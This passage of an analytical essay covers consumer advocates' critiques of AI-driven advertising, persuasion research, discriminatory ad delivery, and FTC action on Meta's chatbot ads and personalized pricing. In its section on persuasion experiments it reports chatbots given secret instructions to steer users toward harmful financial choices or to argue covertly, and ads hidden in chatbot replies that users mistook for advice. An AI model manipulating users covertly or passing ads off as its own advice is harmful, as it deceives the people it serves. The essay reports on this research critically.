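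A better test comes from Meta, where researchers could study real advertising. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite advertisers' text, using click rates from past ads to measure success. In a ten-week experiment with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad versions, advertisers with the new model got 6.7% more clicks than those with an older model trained only to imitate good examples.

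Both groups used an AI writer, so the experiment does not compare AI with human writers. It does support one of CDD's central points, that a system can learn from the public's reactions how to write ads that draw more reactions. But more clicks don't necessarily mean more sales, and clearer wording can attract clicks as easily as manipulative wording.

Chester and Kopp emphasize the tailoring of messages to individuals, but research on its effect is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that a strong general message often persuades nearly as well as a personalized one. One experiment it covers tested three methods of personalizing arguments and found a comparatively small effect. But Salvi and colleagues found in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponent,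 such as age and sex. Without those facts, its lead was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Experiments on conversation

AI has done better in conversation than in one-line ads. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people gave money, whereas most persuasion studies only ask for opinions.

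Still, a donor asked to give to a charity in conversation hears one appeal, while a shopper can compare prices, read reviews or wait a week. An ordinary ad also gets a second or two of attention, far less than a conversation. The result therefore applies mostly to shopping assistants and brand chatbots, and it concerns open persuasion.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert AI persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. If advertising worked the same way, companies would gain more by making their case openly than covertly.

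Persuasion about products may not work the same way as political persuasion. People often hold political opinions for years and have reasons ready to defend them, but few have a settled view on which protein powder to buy, and someone who asks an AI assistant has invited a recommendation. Sabour and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one in *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025), a randomized experiment with 233 people. Some participants discussed financial decisions, including purchases, with an AI that had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful option. Of these, 62.3% shifted toward that option, compared with 35.8% of those who talked to a neutral AI.

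That is the best experimental support for Chester's fear, although the sample was small and the researchers had told the AI to manipulate. Whether a commercial assistant behaves this way depends on the instructions and rewards its owner gives it, which outsiders usually cannot see. People are also poor at spotting paid content in a chat. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang and colleagues put personalized ads into a chatbot's replies. Participants often noticed the brand names, but only 35.2% believed they could identify the advertising, and many took the mentions for helpful advice. They trusted the chatbot less once they learned about the ads, so companies have a commercial reason not to disclose them.

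### Who sees the ads

CDD also objects to how delivery software distributes ads, and the evidence here is older and stronger. In *Discrimination Through Optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues ran job ads on Facebook with identical targeting. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while their ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female. They then tried images that software could detect but that were too faint for people to see. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's software must have been choosing audiences based on the images before any user could react to them.

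Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) found a similar pattern in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. When targeting was neutral, Meta disproportionately showed for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to White users. In 2025 a court in Washington let a civil-rights group's lawsuit over this kind of delivery go ahead.

Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department to even out the delivery of housing ads. In a later audit, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's new system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person.

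These audits concern predictive software, which can favor one group, as in the invented example of the online shop. They show unfair treatment, which is a different wrong from manipulation, and their findings would hold even if generative AI did not exist. Generative tools could reduce or worsen the unfairness, because letting AI change an ad's picture may also change who sees the ad.

Kopp applies the argument to teenagers. In 2024, TikTok stopped letting advertisers use personalized targeting on American teenagers, but she says its delivery software still finds teenagers who respond to an ad. Like Chester's 2023 paper on Meta, her report doesn't include a count of the teenagers reached.

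### Have the critics believed the sales pitch?

Two writers argued in 2020 that critics of online advertising overrate it. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, complained that these critics believe companies' boasts about controlling minds. He thought much of the apparent mind control was something simpler, such as finding people who were already interested or lying to them. Tim Hwang, in *Subprime Attention Crisis*, compared online advertising to the American mortgage market before the 2008 crash. He argued that advertisers were overpaying for something they could not inspect, since many ads went unseen or reached only bots.

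The objection applies to parts of CDD's work, and Chester is open to it because he often quotes sales material. Kopp repeats Amazon's figure that campaigns with AI-generated images return 10.3% more for each dollar of advertising. That figure comes from Amazon's internal data, and advertisers who adopt new tools early may simply be better at advertising. She also reports that Shein's personalized videos on TikTok produced 4.5 times the purchase intent of ordinary ones, citing a marketing agency's article on trends. CDD should be as skeptical of these companies' claims of success as it would be of their descriptions of their own privacy practices.

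CDD has good replies. Meta's controlled experiment on ad text found a real gain, though a far smaller one than the marketing figures suggest. A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If an ad for high-interest loans changes the mind of one reader in a thousand, the average barely moves, but that reader may be the one who can least afford the loan. Hidden influence can also be wrong even when it fails. The covert chatbot in the political experiment changed hardly anyone's opinion, but people might still object if their own assistant did the same. Doctorow himself wanted to end the industry's surveillance and break up its monopolies.

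Advertising companies also say that these tools help small businesses that cannot afford an agency, and there is some support for this. In Meguellati and colleagues' second study, a computer scientist with no training in advertising picked the winning AI ads. OpenAI at first sold ChatGPT ads only to companies that would spend at least $200,000, but it had removed the minimum by May 2026. However, a small shop's rivals get the same tools. If everyone's ads improve, the shops may end up bidding against each other for the same customers, with the extra money going to the platform.

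Small businesses also benefit from tracking. Aridor and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2025) that online shops that depended on Meta's ads lost revenue after Apple restricted tracking on its phones, and small shops were hit hardest. The limits on data that Chester wants would therefore cost some of them money. A ban on hidden ads in chatbots would cost them much less, since a bakery can use AI to make a good picture of its bread without knowing anything about the person who sees it.

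## What has Chester asked the FTC to do, and what has it done?

Chester has asked the FTC to write rules, open investigations and take companies to court. The agency has not adopted the broad privacy rules he wanted, and Meta began using chatbot conversations for advertising on schedule despite his protest. The FTC has done more about prices based on personal data, but Chester thinks its main proposal is so weak that the agency should withdraw it.

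### The FTC's powers

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her decision, and leaving out a fact can mislead as much as stating a false one. A practice is unfair, even if the company tells the truth, if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

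The FTC mostly enforces Section 5 against one company at a time. It can sue, or it can settle through a consent order, which legally binds the company to specific terms. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek fines from a company that breaks a consent order. It can also write rules for a whole industry, but it must first show that a practice is widespread and give opponents a hearing, a process that can take years.

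The agency can also compel companies to answer questions for a study, even without a specific law enforcement purpose, as it explained when it ordered a study of pricing technology in 2024. A policy statement is weaker than any of these tools because it only tells companies how the FTC interprets the law.

### The 2022 request for rules

In August 2022 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, asked the public whether it should write rules on commercial surveillance. Chester responded that November with *CDD Tells FTC It's Time to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Marketing*, which demanded comprehensive rules. Most of his filing recounts complaints that he says the FTC ignored.

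Chester traces the FTC's caution to the "kidvid" affair of the late 1970s, when it tried to restrict television advertising to children. Advertisers persuaded Congress that the FTC had gone too far, and the agency lost much of its power to make rules. In 2006, CDD and the consumer group U.S. PIRG asked the FTC to investigate online tracking. A year later they joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in opposing Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, which the FTC allowed. They complained about tracking on mobile phones in 2009 and about health marketing in 2010. Chester says that he and his allies repeatedly told FTC officials that Google and Facebook were violating their consent orders.

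Chester overstates his case when he writes that the FTC "did nothing". In 2017, for example, the agency accused the television maker Vizio of unfairly collecting people's viewing data without their consent. But cases like this one concerned hidden data collection, not the larger business of tracking people under a published privacy policy, which was Chester's main target. The FTC had not proposed a rule by the time Khan's term as chair ended in January 2025.

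### Connected TV and a new FTC

When Chester and Montgomery released *How TV Watches Us* in October 2024, CDD asked the FTC to investigate the connected TV industry. The Vizio case suggests that Section 5 already covers some of the practices the report describes, because that case also involved content-recognition software. The FTC received CDD's request only a few months before the agency's leadership changed.

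President Trump made Andrew Ferguson, already a commissioner, the chair in January 2025. Christopher Mufarrige became head of consumer protection the next month and soon rejected the language Chester uses. He told an advertising conference that labels such as "surveillance advertising" do "nothing to help us understand the practice", according to AdExchanger's *The FTC's New Consumer Protection Chief Plans To Be Objective*. He said that targeted advertising can be good or bad, and that the evidence of its benefits to consumers was "pretty clear". He thought the FTC under Khan had been too quick to find injury and had not properly weighed costs against benefits.

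Mufarrige has a point about the label "surveillance," which can describe both a supermarket that records what its customers buy and a data broker that sells lists of people with lung cancer. The broker is much more likely to hurt someone. But applying his cost-benefit test requires facts about what companies do with data, and the companies hold most of those facts, so taking the test seriously would be a reason for the FTC to open more investigations.

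In March 2025, Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. A 1935 Supreme Court decision protected commissioners from dismissal without cause, and a lower court ordered Slaughter reinstated. The Supreme Court let the removal stand while it considered the case, and heard arguments that December.

In his September 2026 comment on pricing, Chester blamed "one-party rule" for the FTC's failure to understand the subject. Two Democratic commissioners would probably not have won him the rules he wants, because his own 2022 filing describes 25 years of inaction at a commission that had members of both parties. But they could have published dissents and pressed the majority to explain itself.

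### The letter on Meta's chatbots

On October 30, 2025, the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), EPIC and 34 other groups wrote to the FTC about Meta's plan to use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads. CDD's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) names Chester as one of two contacts. The groups based their case partly on a consent order that already bound Meta and partly on Section 5 of the FTC Act.

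The 2020 order is part of a settlement in which Meta, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion. The groups say it requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of every new or modified practice that uses consumer data, document its safeguards and keep records for the FTC. An independent assessor must also review the privacy program every two years. The groups argue that using chats for advertising is plainly a new practice, so Meta must assess it and the FTC should check the assessment.

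This is their strongest argument, but they offer no evidence that Meta skipped the assessment. This part of the order also gives little support to their demand that Meta suspend the practice, because a duty to assess a risk doesn't require Meta to wait for the FTC's permission.

The order also forbids Meta from misrepresenting the extent to which it keeps users' information private. Meta introduced its AI features in September 2023 and, according to the groups, did not name advertising as a use of the chats until October 2025. But Meta was not misleading anyone by failing to mention something it had not started doing. The argument would be much stronger if Meta had later used chats from before the announcement for advertising, since people had those chats under the old terms. The groups did not raise this possibility.

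The groups' deception argument under Section 5 has a similar problem. They say people reasonably expect their chats to stay out of advertising unless a company clearly tells them otherwise. Meta gave eleven weeks' notice and sent users an email that said "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." The groups complain that this was too brief, but it is fairly plain.

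Their argument is stronger when they doubt that people saw the notice. Someone who ignored an email in October could be confiding in the chatbot by March, with no on-screen reminder of the change. Advance notice therefore weakens the deception claim but doesn't defeat it. The FTC could test the claim by surveying users about what they think Meta does with their chats.

To show unfairness, the groups would have to prove substantial injury, but not that anyone was misled. They list loss of privacy, discrimination, damage to reputation, psychological harm and a chilling effect on what people say. Under its long-standing policy, the FTC looks mainly for financial loss or risks to health and safety. It does not ordinarily count emotional distress, but it accepts that a small harm to a great many people can be substantial. In the Vizio case, the agency treated the secret collection of viewing data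 as an injury, so the groups have a precedent for counting a loss of privacy.

Unlike Vizio's customers, Meta's users had notice, and they can avoid the practice by not talking to Meta's AI. The claim that the injury is unavoidable is stronger for people whose friends tell the chatbot about them, because Meta's privacy policy lets it collect that information too. A woman whose sister asks Meta AI how to help her through a divorce cannot prevent this by avoiding the chatbot herself. The groups do not make this argument, which would require evidence that Meta uses such information for ads.

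They also assert, but do not show, that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. This assertion would probably not persuade Mufarrige, who credits advertising data with keeping the internet free.

The letter ends with five requests. The groups asked the FTC to say publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessments, to open a Section 5 investigation, and to make Meta suspend the practice until the investigation ended. They wanted guidance treating chatbot conversations as sensitive data, which companies could use for advertising only if the user was an adult who had opted in, and never if the user was a minor. They also asked the FTC to finish changing the 2020 order.

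The FTC had proposed those changes in 2023 and later put them on hold. They would bar Meta from making money from minors' data, with narrow exceptions such as security. They would also stop Meta from launching new products until the independent assessor confirmed that its privacy program complied with the order. The launch restriction would come close to the suspension power the groups wanted, so the stalled changes matter more than their place as fourth of the five requests suggests.

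Meta went ahead that December as planned. The FTC does share some of the groups' concern about chatbots. In September 2025 it had opened a study of companion chatbots, noting that children and teenagers may come to trust them as they would a friend.

### Surveillance pricing

In August 2026 the FTC addressed surveillance pricing, the use of data about individuals or groups to set their prices or discounts. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) covers cases in which shoppers expect everyone to see the same price. Under the proposal, a company that personalizes prices in such a market should clearly disclose that it does so, on what basis, and with what kinds of data. Failing to disclose this would probably violate Section 5.

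The FTC gives examples of undisclosed pricing that would concern it. A supermarket might charge a customer more for milk because its data show several children in her home, or a hotel might charge more because it believes a guest is traveling to a funeral. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be adequate disclosure, but telling the customer that it reflects her estimated willingness to pay, based on her earlier purchases on the same account, probably would be.

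Ferguson said the FTC has no legal authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. But the agency's draft leaves open whether some personalized pricing could be unfair even when a company discloses everything. Chester wants the FTC to use Section 5 against such pricing.

In his comment, Chester rejects disclosure as a remedy. "Decades of scholarly research show that disclosure doesn't work," he writes, but he cites none of it. He wants the FTC to withdraw the statement and sue companies over the data collection that makes such pricing possible, and he wants Congress to investigate the agency. The House Oversight Committee (2026) instead applauded the proposal and asked for a briefing to help its own inquiry into pricing.

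The FTC expects informed shoppers to protect themselves by browsing privately, hiding their location or going to another store. But private browsing does not help a customer who must log in to a loyalty account to get a discount, and switching stores does not help if the nearest rival also personalizes its prices.

An invented example shows why Chester concentrates on loyalty programs and coupons. A supermarket sells coffee for $8. It raises the shelf price to $9 and sends $2 coupons to the half of its customers who, according to its data, might otherwise shop elsewhere. If everyone keeps buying, the average price is still $8, but loyal customers pay $9 and the others pay $7. Every customer sees the same shelf label, and those who pay more may never learn that the coupons exist. Chester quotes Kroger's data company advertising something similar, an offer to "win back households using relevant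 incentives". Much of the rest of his evidence concerns advertising and customer data, and little of it shows that anyone paid a different price.

Chester does not consider that disclosure could still work by leading companies to drop pricing reasons they would be ashamed to state, even if most customers never read the notice. Few hotels, for example, would want to tell a guest that her room costs more because of a funeral. Other advocates see disclosure as worth having. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) takes that view in its title, and the Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for disclosure and limits on harmful uses of data. EPIC and its allies urged the FTC to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice. All three positions would let the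 agency build on its draft.

MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, also wanted the statement withdrawn, but because it thought the FTC lacked evidence of a widespread problem. Ars Technica's *Personalized pricing is "abhorrent," but FTC limits may increase costs, critics say* (2026) described fears that limits would end discounts that some people depend on. In the coffee example, a ban on targeted coupons might save loyal customers a dollar and make the others pay a dollar more. The FTC accepts that the extent and effects of personalized pricing are unclear, although it cites research suggesting that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods improve.

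The public had until September 25 to comment on the FTC's proposed statement, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), and it appears to have remained a proposal into December. Even a final version would not bind companies. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) criticizes the proposal but welcomes its nonbinding status as a sign that the FTC recognizes the limits of its authority.

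On October 28, the FTC (2026) announced a compulsory study of personalized prices and pay. It ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, how they pay gig workers. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to answer. Chester's comment had described the data businesses of United, Instacart and Walmart, but these are obvious companies to study, and nothing shows that he influenced the choice.

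*Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) describes a consumer experiment that shows why the FTC needs to compel answers. Volunteers shopped for identical baskets on Instacart at the same time, and researchers analyzed the results from 193 of them. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said it had assigned customers to the prices at random and did not use their personal data. The volunteers had no way to check this explanation, but the FTC can demand documents that would show whether it is true.

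### The turn to the states and Congress

CDD now puts much of its effort into legislation. It supports COPPA 2.0, a bill the Senate passed that would extend children's privacy protections to teenagers, and it addressed *The Persuasion Pipeline* to California. State officials have obtained more from Meta than CDD has through its petitions to the FTC. In August 2026, Meta settled with state attorneys general over harm to young people. By CDD's account, Meta agreed to pay roughly $17 billion over ten years, shut Instagram down overnight for minors' accounts, limit their daily use and remove "like" counts.

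In CDD's statement on the settlement, Kopp welcomed these changes but said they reached "the features of Meta's platforms but not the engine that drives them", meaning advertising. She calculated that the yearly payment equals about ten days of Meta's profit. Her criticism is mostly fair, but the settlement does affect the advertising business to some extent. She describes young people's attention as the inventory that Meta sells, and a daily limit and an overnight shutdown reduce that inventory.

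Kopp's 2026 report proposes four principles for new laws. Companies would have to disclose what their systems, including those that choose ads, are built to maximize. Lawmakers would ban advertising to children in AI products, or at least targeted advertising, and would also ban companies from optimizing for persuadability, inferring emotions for commercial purposes, and using measured results to shape the next ad. A company would be responsible for what its systems do to minors as a group, whether or not it knew that a user was a child. Companies could not avoid these duties by obtaining consent, and independent auditors would examine commercial influence in their models.

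These rules would limit what a system may do as well as what data a company may hold, because Kopp wants the law to cover cohort inference too. The first principle is mainly meant to inform regulators and researchers, who have more time and expertise than shoppers, so it need not conflict with Chester's criticism of disclosure.

Some of the bans would be hard to enforce. Meta could argue that its ordinary ad delivery predicts sales, not susceptibility, and so falls outside a ban on optimizing for persuadability. If lawmakers defined persuadability broadly enough to include predicted sales, they would outlaw most automated advertising to minors, and it would be simpler to ban that advertising explicitly.

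Judging a system by its effects on minors is more practical, but it requires knowing which users are minors. Suppose that minors make up 20% of an app's users and 35% of the people who see an energy drink ad. Under the approach in CDD's August statement, the company would have to show that it was not using a banned technique on them. To calculate those percentages, the company might collect more data about every user's age. CDD, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay objected to such collection in March 2026, when they told the FTC that its new policy on age verification let websites gather personal information from every user to find the children. Auditors could avoid some of this data collection by estimating the ages of an ad's audience from a sample of volunteers.

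Free speech is another obstacle, because American courts protect truthful advertising for legal products. A government that restricts such advertising must show that the rule directly serves an important interest and goes no further than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. A ban on every ad that a 17-year-old might see in a chatbot would be hard to defend, because it would cover honest ads for colleges and summer jobs. Lawmakers could much more easily ban ads disguised as a chatbot's own advice, since the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

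The rules would also reduce companies' revenue, because advertisers would pay less for ads whose results they could not measure. Companies might respond by charging young users or offering them fewer free services. Meta says it already limits ad targeting of minors, so it would probably lose less from a ban on personalized ads to them than from a similar rule for adults.
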